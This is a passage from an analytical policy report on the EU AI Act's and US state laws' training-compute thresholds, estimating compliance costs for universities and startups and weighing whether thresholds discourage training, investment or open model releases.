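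A threshold of 10^26 would soon be out of date as a way of selecting the frontier, though. In Epoch AI's median scenario, it would meet Erben and colleagues' target of ten to twenty models for less than a year, during 2026. Compute for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, so raising the threshold tenfold offsets only about a year and a half of growth.

Raising the threshold once to 10^26 FLOP would protect startups and universities into the 2030s, even if it helped the AI Office only briefly. For small developers, the price of reaching the threshold is what matters, and at the rates above, 10^26 FLOP would take seven to nine years to become as cheap as 10^25 is now.

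The main risk is that a developer might build a dangerous model with less than 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues answer that the Commission can still designate such a model individually. But Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal Commission document from early 2026 put off work on the criteria for such designations, so this safeguard may be weaker than it sounds. Raising the threshold would make designation more important, so it would make sense to settle the criteria first.

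### Lowering it

The argument for lowering the threshold is that developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. Epoch AI cites estimates of this gain ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. To keep covering the abilities that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023, the EU would have to lower its threshold at the same rate.

After three years, the systemic-risk threshold would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the slow rate and 6.7 × 10^22 at the fast rate, the latter below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Apertus would exceed the systemic-risk threshold at either rate, and EuroLLM-22B would exceed it at the fast rate. A threshold that tracked model ability would put the heaviest duties on the developers least able to bear them, and any specific figure would be hard to defend because the rate is uncertain.

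The argument has some force, because a dangerous ability is still dangerous when a smaller developer acquires it. But Erben and colleagues point out that society can adapt in the meantime, for instance by using other AI models for defence. They would use other regulatory tools first and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

Thresholds face a harder problem if developers improve models mainly after the initial training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this later stage, which taught the model to reason. If companies could keep making large gains by improving the same base model with little extra compute, total compute would be a poor measure of ability, and neither raising nor lowering the threshold would help. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this happening in 2025.

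### Tying it to the largest runs

Lawmakers could also make the threshold adjust automatically. One option in the JRC study is to set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $100 million to reach. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, only four models have estimates above that level, one each from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Some of the eight models without an estimate may also exceed it.

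Another option is to raise the threshold in line with the general trend in training compute. A threshold that started at 10^25 when the Act entered into force in August 2024 and grew four- to fivefold a year would have reached 1.6–2.5 × 10^26 by August 2026.

Either version would suit small developers better than any fixed threshold. The largest runs grow several times faster than chip prices fall, so the cost of reaching an indexed threshold would roughly triple or quadruple each year, while the cost of reaching a fixed one would fall.

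Erben and colleagues discuss practical drawbacks of indexing. A startup training a model near the threshold could not be sure whether the rules would cover it when training finished. Leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. For example, a company that announced an enormous run would raise the threshold and might free its own smaller models from the rules. The largest run may also be secret, in which case the index would track the largest disclosed run instead.

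They therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with a formal review twice a year. At current growth rates, a threshold meant to last six months would have to allow for a doubling in the compute used by the largest training runs. They also suggest that the regulator publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall. Developers could then plan training runs, which take two to six months, without fearing that the rules would change halfway through.

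### What the Commission has done

The Act leaves the decision largely to the Commission, which can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law. The Parliament and the member states can block such an act but do not have to vote for it. The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year (European Commission, 2025), but the threshold has no such timetable. Article 51 requires a change only "when necessary". It mentions better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, which is a reason to raise it, so it does not settle which way the threshold will move.

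The Commission planned to brief the member states on an update in September 2025. By February 2026 a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarised the same internal document. Bertuzzi reported that by April it had still not committed to a change. Enforcement began in August with the threshold unchanged.

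The threshold "is currently under review", according to the European Commission's undated overview, *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Commission does not appear to have published a new figure or a date for deciding on one. A startup planning a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2027 should therefore expect to notify the Commission. It may find the regulator approachable, since the Commission says it prefers informal technical discussions to formal powers for checking compliance.

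In the United States, each state's statute includes the 10^26 figure. California has the clearest process for revisiting it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any change.

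## What does compliance cost a small developer?

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of these laws. The available figures are forecasts, mostly made before the duties applied, and some of the best known concern different rules. The estimates below put the first-year cost for a small developer in the EU's lower tier (10^23 to 10^25 FLOP) between about €3,000 and €60,000. For a startup whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the range is roughly €0.7 million to €4 million and depends mostly on guesses about staffing. All comparisons treat one euro as one dollar.

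### The American forecasts

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's executive order. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations would have had to notify the department by email every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. It described them all as "well-resourced technology companies" and concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small entities.

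If fifteen companies shared 5,000 hours of compliance work, each would spend an average of 333 hours. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) cites hourly wages of $42.67 for a compliance officer and $100.61 for a lawyer, taken from a California study. At those rates, 333 hours would cost between $14,000 and $34,000, or at most 0.02% of the price of a 10^26 run. If only five companies shared the same total, the average would rise to 1,000 hours each.

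CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, replied that the 333-hour estimate "vastly underestimates" the work, especially with quarterly reports, but gave no alternative figure. Rinehart found one in the trade press from the head of a cryptocurrency payments firm, who put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That would pay for three or four full-time workers at the lawyer's wage, but it is at most 0.6% of the cost of a 10^26 training run.

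Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours of compliance work in the first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he used a similar method for New York's RAISE Act and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At the lawyer's wage, the first year would cost $108,000 to $283,000.

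These estimates are weak evidence because they are a chatbot's guesses rather than records of actual work. The New York estimates are also for an earlier version of the law that required outside audits. Under the amended law, a startup with few sales has only the basic duties, which should take much less time.

Official forecasts are unreliable too. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, of 200 official estimates of paperwork. One was as much as $270 million too low, and another was more than 12 million hours too high. President Trump revoked the executive order four months after the Commerce Department made its proposal, so nobody could check the 5,000-hour estimate against experience.

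The order left open whether universities were covered. The proposed rule would have covered them, because it defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warned that the thresholds could burden open-source projects, but the public and non-profit projects all used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

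### The main European estimate

The most detailed estimate for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published it while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. It priced each task separately:

| Cost per model | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €363,000 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
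| External evaluations | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €0.82 million | €0.98 million | €1.41 million |
| Share of total investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that the internal evaluations would take five extra staff three months, at San Francisco salaries. Two would be specialists in attacking models, each paid about €425,000 a year, and three would be legal or operations officers, each paid €200,000. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute.

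The Future Society estimated that an external evaluation of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would cost about €92,000. This covers ten expert-days at $3,000 each, €30,000 in fixed fees and a month of the developer's own staff time. The Future Society then added 10% because it expected one model in ten to fail and need a second evaluation. It put the failure rate at 50% for a 10^25 model and 90% for a 10^26 model, which also needs a longer evaluation.

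The estimate doesn't fit either tier of the final Act well. It follows a stricter European Parliament draft that would have required evaluations and a quality management system (formal procedures for checking one's own work) even for smaller models. The final Act requires neither below 10^25 FLOP, so most of the €0.82 million would not apply to a 10^24 FLOP model. Above 10^25, the estimate is probably too low in one respect, because it omits the cost of cybersecurity and incident reports.

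The percentages are also lower than a small developer would face. The Future Society divided the compliance cost by the price of buying the chips and other hardware, plus €41 million for a year's salaries, a figure based on half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs. A startup usually rents its chips, which brings the cost of a 10^25 run to $14–21 million. The same €0.98 million compliance cost is 5–7% of that, more than ten times the published 0.42%.

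The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, called the costs "negligible". Critics of the Act disagree but have not produced a comparable calculation. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, for example, Nagrath (2026) refers to "significant compliance costs" for American firms without saying how large they are.

### From 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

In this tier, compliance is mostly writing and legal advice, and no official body seems to have estimated what it costs. The European Commission's main cost assessment dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules for models. When the Commission proposed amending the Act in 2025, it published new calculations in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). These cover high-risk systems, staff training and the cost of supervision, but include no figure for the duties of model providers.

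The rough estimate below is for a developer's first model. It uses the Commission's rate of €40 an hour for staff time. The numbers of hours and the outside lawyer's rate of €300 an hour are assumptions.

| First-year cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the data summary and copyright policy | 60 hours: €2,400 | 300 hours: €12,000 |
| Legal advice | 10 hours in-house at €100: €1,000 | 60 hours from a law firm at €300: €18,000 |
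| **Total with a free and open licence** | **€3,400** | **€30,000** |
| Technical documentation and information for other firms | €8,000 | €30,000 |
| **Total with another licence** | **€11,400** | **€60,000** |

The documentation figures come from the rules for high-risk systems, the closest comparison for which cost estimates exist. The low figure is the European Commission's estimate for two similar kinds of paperwork. The high figure is the top of the range that The Future Society took from the 2021 assessment.

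Compliance should cost less after the first year. The California study that Rinehart describes assumed that updating a risk assessment costs 15–30% as much as the first year's work. At that rate, a developer would pay about €500 to €9,000 a year for a model with an open licence, or €1,700 to €18,000 for a model with another licence. A new model would need its own data summary but could share the copyright policy.

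The cost of legal advice varies most between the two cases. Oliver Howley, a partner at the law firm Proskauer, told TechRepublic in 2025 that startups were having the hardest time because they lacked in-house lawyers to help with the documents. He also said the required level of detail was unclear. A developer that discloses too much about its data may reveal trade secrets or invite a copyright dispute, so it may pay for advice on even a short form. Universities often have a legal office, but its lawyers may not know this law.

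The table leaves out the engineering work of respecting copyright opt-outs, which could cost more than preparing all the documents. The Apertus team does not seem to have published how many staff hours its filtering took. A group can avoid much of this work by training on a public dataset that is already filtered. The table also leaves out the cost of a representative in the EU, whom a provider based elsewhere has to pay unless it releases its model under an open licence.

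Industry objections to the Code of Practice add little to the cost figures because none included a cost estimate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, although Google worried about trade secrets and slower innovation, and Meta refused. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, CCIA's European branch complained that signatories would bear a higher regulatory burden and that the rules on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse in the final version. CCIA thought the safety chapter had become simpler.

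### Above 10^25 FLOP

A startup in the upper tier needs the same documents, but they are a small part of its costs. Most of the money goes on evaluators and permanent staff:

| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and external evaluations, per model | €0.35 million | €1.24 million |
| Documentation and safety procedures, per model | €0.03 million | €0.72 million |
| Staff for security, incident reports and risk management, per year | €0.3 million | €2 million |
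| **First-year total** | **About €0.7 million** | **About €4 million** |

The low case starts from The Future Society's figures for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. It halves the salaries, because The Future Society notes that San Francisco pay is two to three times the European level, and leaves out the cost of the quality management system. The high case doubles the original figures.

The staffing row is the weakest part. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: owning each risk, supporting and monitoring that work, giving assurance that it is sound, and overseeing it all. The provider must also give the people responsible enough money, information and computing power. The low case has three people sharing the work at €100,000 a year each, and the high case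 has ten at €200,000 each. Neither includes security equipment or the computing power for tests.

External evaluations could cost more than The Future Society expected, because it assumed a mature market with routine procedures. The AI Office is still working out how to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Office discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. If few firms meet the final criteria, those that do can charge more.

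The leading companies already do much of this work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. The Act's added cost for such a company is mainly for adjusting and reporting what it already does, while a startup entering this tier may have to build the whole programme. The startup would spend some of that money even without the law, though, because it would want to protect a $15 million model from theft.

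### The same cost for three training runs

Compliance costs grow much more slowly than training costs. Describing a model with 400 billion parameters takes about as long as describing one with 8 billion, and a lawyer charges the same to read the Act for either. In The Future Society's estimate, the total rises by 44% between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP while the training compute rises tenfold. The burden on a developer is therefore easiest to see as a ratio:

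burden = compliance cost ÷ cost of the training run

| First-year compliance cost | $200,000 run | $15 million run | $500 million run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tier, open licence, low case ($3,400) | 1.7% | 0.02% | Not applicable |
| Lower tier, open licence, high case ($30,000) | 15% | 0.2% | Not applicable |
| Lower tier, other licence, high case ($60,000) | 30% | 0.4% | Not applicable |
| Upper tier, low case ($0.7 million) | Not applicable | 5% | 0.1% |
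| Upper tier, high case ($4 million) | Not applicable | 27% | 0.8% |

A $200,000 training run uses about 10^23 FLOP, so the developer may have just entered the lower tier. If it keeps its weights private and has to hire a law firm, it could spend almost a third as much on compliance as on chips. With an open licence and some help from a university's legal office, compliance would cost less than 2% as much as the chips.

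A startup's $15 million training run could fall on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, depending on chip prices and utilisation. Below the threshold, compliance adds less than 0.5% to the cost of the run. Just above it, compliance adds between 5% and 27%, while a company that spends $500 million on a run pays less than 1% for the same duties.

These ratios overstate compliance's share of a whole project's budget, which also covers salaries, data and earlier experiments. If a university's $200,000 run is part of a $1 million project, the $30,000 in the second row falls from 15% to 3%. However, a group that wins free time on a public supercomputer may have very little cash to pay a lawyer.

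### Figures that measure other rules

The compliance cost estimates most often quoted for the AI Act are €400,000 and 17% of development costs. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies both to "AI systems and models". But *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, which predates the rules for general-purpose models. It gives the €400,000 as a high estimate for some types of AI systems. Most of that sum is probably for the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk systems, since the Commission estimated in 2021 that one would cost about €330,000.

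High-risk rules depend on what a product is for, not on training compute. A startup that sells software for ranking job applicants may have to meet them even if its model is tiny. A university that publishes a general chatbot model trained with 10^24 FLOP does not, unless it also offers the model for a high-risk purpose. The 17% figure is therefore not evidence against the compute thresholds, because the costs it measures would remain if the EU abolished them.

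Surveys also mix up the two sets of rules. The European Commission surveyed companies in its AI Pact, a scheme for early preparation for the Act, and received 44 responses, nearly half from companies with more than 750 employees. A fifth of respondents expected compliance costs to rise by over 80% if technical standards were not ready in time, but the Commission used that answer to estimate the cost of the high-risk rules.

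Some official figures only loosely match the evidence from the same survey. About 36% of respondents put the yearly cost of the staff-training duty at up to €10,000. The Commission judged this too high for a typical company and assumed €1,000 instead. It multiplied that by 222,750 companies to estimate savings of €223 million a year, none of which relates to the compute thresholds. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the Commission's savings estimates "overly simplistic and one-sided".

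### A rough total for universities and startups

No one has measured the total cost to small developers. Estimating it requires the number of developers in each tier, which is uncertain, and the cost to each developer, which is even less certain. Epoch AI's count of models suggests that a hundred or more developers of all sizes had passed 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. Twelve developers, most of them large companies, had passed 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025.

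The low case assumes that 50 universities, non-profits and startups are in the EU's lower tier and that one startup is in the upper tier. The high case assumes 200 in the lower tier and five in the upper tier, to allow for growth since 2025. Both cases assume that half of the lower-tier developers use an open licence and that each developer releases one model.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
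| Lower tier, first year | 50 × €7,400 = €0.37 million | 200 × €45,000 = €9 million |
| Upper tier, first year | 1 × €0.7 million = €0.7 million | 5 × €4 million = €20 million |
| **Total, first year** | **About €1 million** | **About €29 million** |
| Each later year without a new model | About €0.4 million | About €13 million |

The American state laws add almost nothing to compliance costs for universities and ordinary startups, because their training runs are far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. For comparison, the European Commission's 2021 assessment estimated that the high-risk rules would cost all providers together between €100 million and €500 million a year.

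The few startups in the upper tier account for about two thirds of the total in both cases. If the upper-tier threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP and all of these startups fell below it, the high case would drop from €29 million to a little over €9 million. The lower tier includes far more developers, but each pays a modest amount.

The total also leaves out the time developers spend finding out that the rules do not apply to them. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out that researchers who suspect their work is covered have to assess this themselves, and describes the Act's requirements as a substantial documentation burden for an ordinary machine-learning researcher. When the Commission asked small and medium-sized firms about their difficulties with the Act as a whole, the most common answer, given by 30%, was uncertainty about its scope and which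 rules applied. If a thousand academic groups each spent one working day checking whether they were covered, the time would cost €320,000 at the Commission's hourly rate, nearly as much as the low case for all small developers in the lower tier.

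## Can a threshold discourage developers who stay below it?

A threshold can change the plans of developers who never cross it. A startup might train a smaller model than it wanted to, or lose investors who expect legal trouble later. A university might decide not to release a finished model, to be safe, or a company might stop publishing models that university researchers use. An estimate of compliance costs would not include these losses, and hardly anyone has tried to measure them.

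Supporters of thresholds acknowledge this risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues concede that a low threshold could impede smaller developers and research institutions, the latter "when putting AI models to use outside of research". By this wording, the risk to a university arises when it releases a model rather than when it does research. They give no example of a project that a threshold has harmed, but they advise regulators to study the effects on the wider market before changing a threshold.

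### Not knowing whether the rules apply

A research group that cannot tell whether the AI Act covers its model can pay a lawyer, delay the release or keep the weights private. Keeping them private is free and safe, because the Act imposes no duties for a model that stays in the laboratory. But this option probably harms science the most, because other researchers cannot use or check the model.

The threshold itself causes little of the doubt, because a group planning a run of 6 × 10^21 FLOP can easily work out that it is far below 10^23. It is harder to tell whether an exception applies. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* points out that a model below 10^23 may still count as general-purpose if there is evidence that it is general and capable enough.

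The upper tier has a similar exception. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model from the startup EvolutionaryScale, as a systemic-risk model under Article 51(1)(b). ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A startup therefore cannot rule out the heavier duties just by staying below the threshold.

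This argument is open to doubt because a protein model would first have to qualify as general-purpose, which it could do only by being versatile. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had also postponed work on its designation criteria, so a designation of this kind was probably not coming soon.

Summaries of the law can add to the confusion. Pinsent Masons gives the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model as a third of 10^25 FLOP, but the Commission uses that figure only when the original model's training compute is unknown. For Llama 3.1 405B, the actual limit is almost four times as high. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either figure, so the mistake would not harm most startups.

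Developers would be more uncertain under a law without numbers, because the 10^23 figure lets most groups avoid judging how general their models are. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* says the upper tier's threshold currently covers only models at or near the frontier, and names GPT-4o, Grok 4 and Mistral Large 2.

That leaves a fairly small set of groups in real doubt, mainly universities that train above 10^23 and want to publish the weights without becoming commercial suppliers. Critics of the Act tend to focus on other developers. Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real".

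### Training less to stay under the line

Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute thresholds affect companies differently from size thresholds. American banking law treats larger banks more strictly, which distorts their decisions, but companies generally want to grow. Compute is a cost, so developers already want to use less of it for the same result, and a threshold gives them "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute".

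Ball mainly worries that thresholds will stop working as developers become more efficient. He mentions a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He would stop using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, though he accepts that governments could still use them to require reports from frontier developers.

Cheaper training benefits a small developer, whatever its effect on the regulator. A threshold would do harm if it led a startup to give up a better model just to avoid the duties. Even then, the price of chips would be a much stronger reason than the law to use less compute. Cutting 10% of the compute in a $15 million run saves $1.5 million with or without a threshold. The law affects the decision mostly when the planned run is slightly over the threshold, because a small cut then also saves the whole cost of compliance.

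### What happened at 50 employees in France

Many French firms reach the labour-law threshold of 50 employees. At that size, a firm must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Employees cost money, as chips do, and an unusual number of French firms stay just below the threshold.

Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the damage. The duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to society was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost somewhat less, and small firms were the main winners, probably because large firms hire fewer people, which holds down wages and lets exempt firms hire more cheaply.

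A compute threshold could help small AI developers by burdening the companies that compete with them for chips and researchers. But compliance adds less than 1% to the cost of a $500 million training run, so any advantage would be very small.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, asked whether the same threshold made firms less inventive. They matched patents to 182,347 French firms for 1994 to 2007. The share of firms with a patent rose almost in a straight line with the number of employees, then fell sharply just before 50.

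Firms near 50 employees might differ from others for reasons unrelated to the threshold, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at how firms responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Firms normally patented more, but those just below the threshold increased their patenting much less, which suggests they did not want to grow.

The paper's mathematical model explains the pattern. A firm owns a number of product lines and does research to win more. In each line, its rate of innovation depends on the profit that one more line would bring:

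innovation per line ∝ (profit from one more line)^(1 ÷ (η − 1))

The symbol η measures how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm does more of it. The paper sets η to 1.5, which makes the exponent 2. It treats the regulation as a 2.6% tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. With the paper's other parameter values, a firm reaches 50 employees at about 14 product lines.

When a firm one line below the threshold adds another, the tax applies to all 14 lines at once. The gain from growing falls to about 1 − 14 × 0.026, or 0.64, of what it would have been, and innovation falls with the square of that fraction. A firm already above the threshold loses only 2.6% of the gain.

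| Size of firm | Innovation per line, compared with no regulation |
|---|---|
| More than one step below the threshold | 100% |
| One step below | About 40% |
| Above the threshold | About 95% |

Aghion and colleagues estimate that the regulation reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Most of the loss comes from firms above the threshold, because there are many of them and they do more research. The loss is confined to incremental patents. A firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway has a reason to pursue an innovation big enough to take it well past.

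The top row of the table applies to most universities and startups. A group using 5% of 10^23 FLOP is far below the threshold, and a university using 7 × 10^23 is far below 10^25. In the French model, firms in that position innovate as if the threshold did not exist. The middle row applies to a startup planning a run slightly above 10^25.

The comparison has limits. French firms reach 50 employees through ordinary growth, while few small developers have any prospect of a $15 million training run. The French duties also grow with the firm, whereas the cost of complying with the AI Act is largely fixed for each model. In the basic economic model, a firm's owner plans only one step ahead. The main results hold in a version with longer-lived owners, but a startup whose investors plan several years ahead might start to worry about the threshold while it is further below it.

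### Which AI developers would shrink a run?

A similar calculation gives a rough idea of how wide the affected range is in AI. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value, and that a startup had planned to keep spending until another dollar on chips brought in only a dollar. If r is the planned compute divided by the threshold, it pays to cut the run back to the threshold when

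r × ln(r) − r + 1 < compliance cost ÷ cost of a run at the threshold

The term r × ln(r) is the value lost by training a smaller model, and r − 1 is the money saved on chips. The compliance costs below are the lowest and highest first-year estimates for each EU tier.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Compliance cost | Largest planned run worth cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 | $3,400 | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
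| 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 | $60,000 | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $15 million | $0.7 million | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $15 million | $4 million | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The assumption about value is a guess. A model that stays in use also brings staff costs every year, and counting three years of them in the most expensive case raises the last figure to about 2.2 × 10^25. Even then, the affected range extends only about one doubling of compute above each threshold. A startup planning 5 × 10^25 FLOP would lose more by shrinking the run than by complying, and one planning 5 × 10^24 has no reason to change its plans.

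Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large and Zhipu's GLM-4 were both in that range. They came out before the duties applied, so they are no evidence of how a startup would behave now. Among the public projects, neither EuroLLM-22B nor the largest Apertus model was just above a threshold, so neither project would have gained anything from a smaller run.

Apertus is the model most worth monitoring, because each update brings its total training compute closer to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. A team in that position could stop updating its model just below the threshold, or start a new model to reset the count, which would waste the compute already used.

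A threshold could also affect how developers train. Erben and colleagues warn that any definition of cumulative compute rewards designs that meet its wording but evade its purpose. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger network, the total is 10^26 FLOP. They suggest counting only the largest model's compute, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. They admit that counting this way could help a developer hide compute, though they saw no evidence that anyone was doing so.

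Universities might face a version of this problem if they pool their machines. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that most universities have at best a few hundred chips for all their staff, and could do much more by training models jointly across several sites. Ten universities with 300 H100s each would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months at 40% utilisation. This would require long-distance training methods that lose almost no speed, which did not exist when Ball wrote. All the compute would still count toward the threshold, although splitting the run between sites would make it harder for a regulator to notice.

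If developers were avoiding the upper threshold, models should cluster just below 10^25 FLOP, as French firms do just below 50 employees. Nobody appears to have reported such a cluster, but public data would be unlikely to reveal one because many estimates of training compute are too rough.

### Investors who look ahead

Investors in a small startup care about what the company may become. If growth will eventually bring expensive duties, they might pay less for a share of the company or invest elsewhere, years before any duty applies. No published study appears to have measured this effect for compute thresholds. The closest evidence is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

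*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture investment in the EU with investment elsewhere from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 31% for ventures that depended heavily on data and 30.3% for ventures up to three years old. The effect was larger for businesses selling to consumers than for those selling to other firms.

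A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar figures, so a booming American market probably doesn't explain the result on its own. The timing also points to the law, since investment fell much more after the rules took effect in 2018 than after the EU adopted them in 2016. The drop was largest in the first six months and only part of it lasted through the next six, so some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

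A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU and turned to ventures closer to home. When they did invest in the EU, they relied more on joint deals, particularly those led by a European investor, which partly offset the decline. The think tank ITIF (2025) summarises the results as 21% fewer deals led by Americans and a 13% fall in the amount they invested.

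These effects are large, and they hit the youngest companies hardest. But the GDPR has no threshold that exempts young companies from its main duties, so a startup that collects personal data has to comply from its first day. The effect was larger for companies that were more exposed to those duties. The general-purpose rules usually don't apply to a startup training with 10^22 FLOP, so the 26% figure can't be carried over to it.

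The expected cost of crossing the threshold later is also small. If an investor sees a 10% chance that a startup will cross 10^25 FLOP, and compliance would then cost $4 million, the expected cost is $400,000, or under 1% of a $50 million investment. The startup would have to pay the $4 million only if it had done well enough to fund a very large training run. A sale to a large company should add little compliance cost, since a buyer that trains frontier models already has a compliance programme.

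Investors may still dislike risks they cannot quantify. INFORMS reports that uncertainty about what regulators would accept is one explanation for the GDPR effect. Enforcement of the AI Act's rules for models began only in August 2026, so there is little experience to reassure investors. This could matter to a company like Mistral. For a startup that builds products on someone else's model, the rules for high-risk systems and the GDPR itself are more obvious reasons for an investor to hesitate.

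### Has a threshold kept open models out of Europe?

Most academic groups adapt or study models that others have trained. If burdensome duties led large companies to stop publishing model weights, this would hurt those groups more than any paperwork they had to file themselves. The strongest complaint against California's SB 1047 was about this risk.

The best-documented withdrawal came in July 2024, when Meta told Axios it would not release an upcoming Llama model in the EU. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), the model would handle images, audio and video as well as text, and Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A month earlier, Apple had said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in Europe, also because of regulation, but those are consumer product features that researchers could not have built on.

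Meta's statement did not name a law. According to heise online's *Meta*, it was unclear whether the cause was the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Most of the evidence points to the GDPR. Silicon Republic, citing Axios, says the reason was Meta's worry about training on Europeans' data, and the company had recently shelved a plan to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram.

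Meta and other companies later made a similar complaint in an open letter. They wrote that interventions by data protection authorities had created "huge uncertainty" about what the companies could use for training, according to GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws*. An analyst told GZERO Media that authorities in different countries had reached different conclusions about collecting data from the web.

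Meta's other release that month is the best evidence that the compute threshold was not the obstacle. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* notes that the text-only Llama 3.1 family would be available to users in the EU, though the training compute of its largest model is nearly four times the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. Meta withheld a different model because of the kind of data it used.

Meta might not do the same today, because a company releasing a similar model now would have to meet the systemic-risk duties from the start. There appears to be no documented case of a university or startup cancelling a project, training a smaller model or leaving the EU because of a compute threshold. Such decisions would be easy to miss, though, because developers have little reason to announce models they chose not to train.

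Fully open models have become rarer. *Apertus 1.5*, a paper by the model's developers (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), attributes the decline to the growing complexity and cost of developing language models. It does not cite regulation as a cause.

Academic groups could also manage without some of the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes of memory in the usual 16-bit format, and four H100s have 320 gigabytes in total. A group with four of these chips could run a heavily compressed copy but could not retrain the full model, so it is more likely to work with a model of 8 billion parameters. A company could keep publishing models with 8 billion or even 70 billion parameters without entering the upper tier, provided it did not train the 70-billion-parameter models on much more data than the Apertus team used.

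In the EU's lower tier, the open-source exemption encourages developers to release their models openly. That incentive disappears above 10^25 FLOP, so if the AI Act reduces the supply of open models, it will probably do so among the largest ones.

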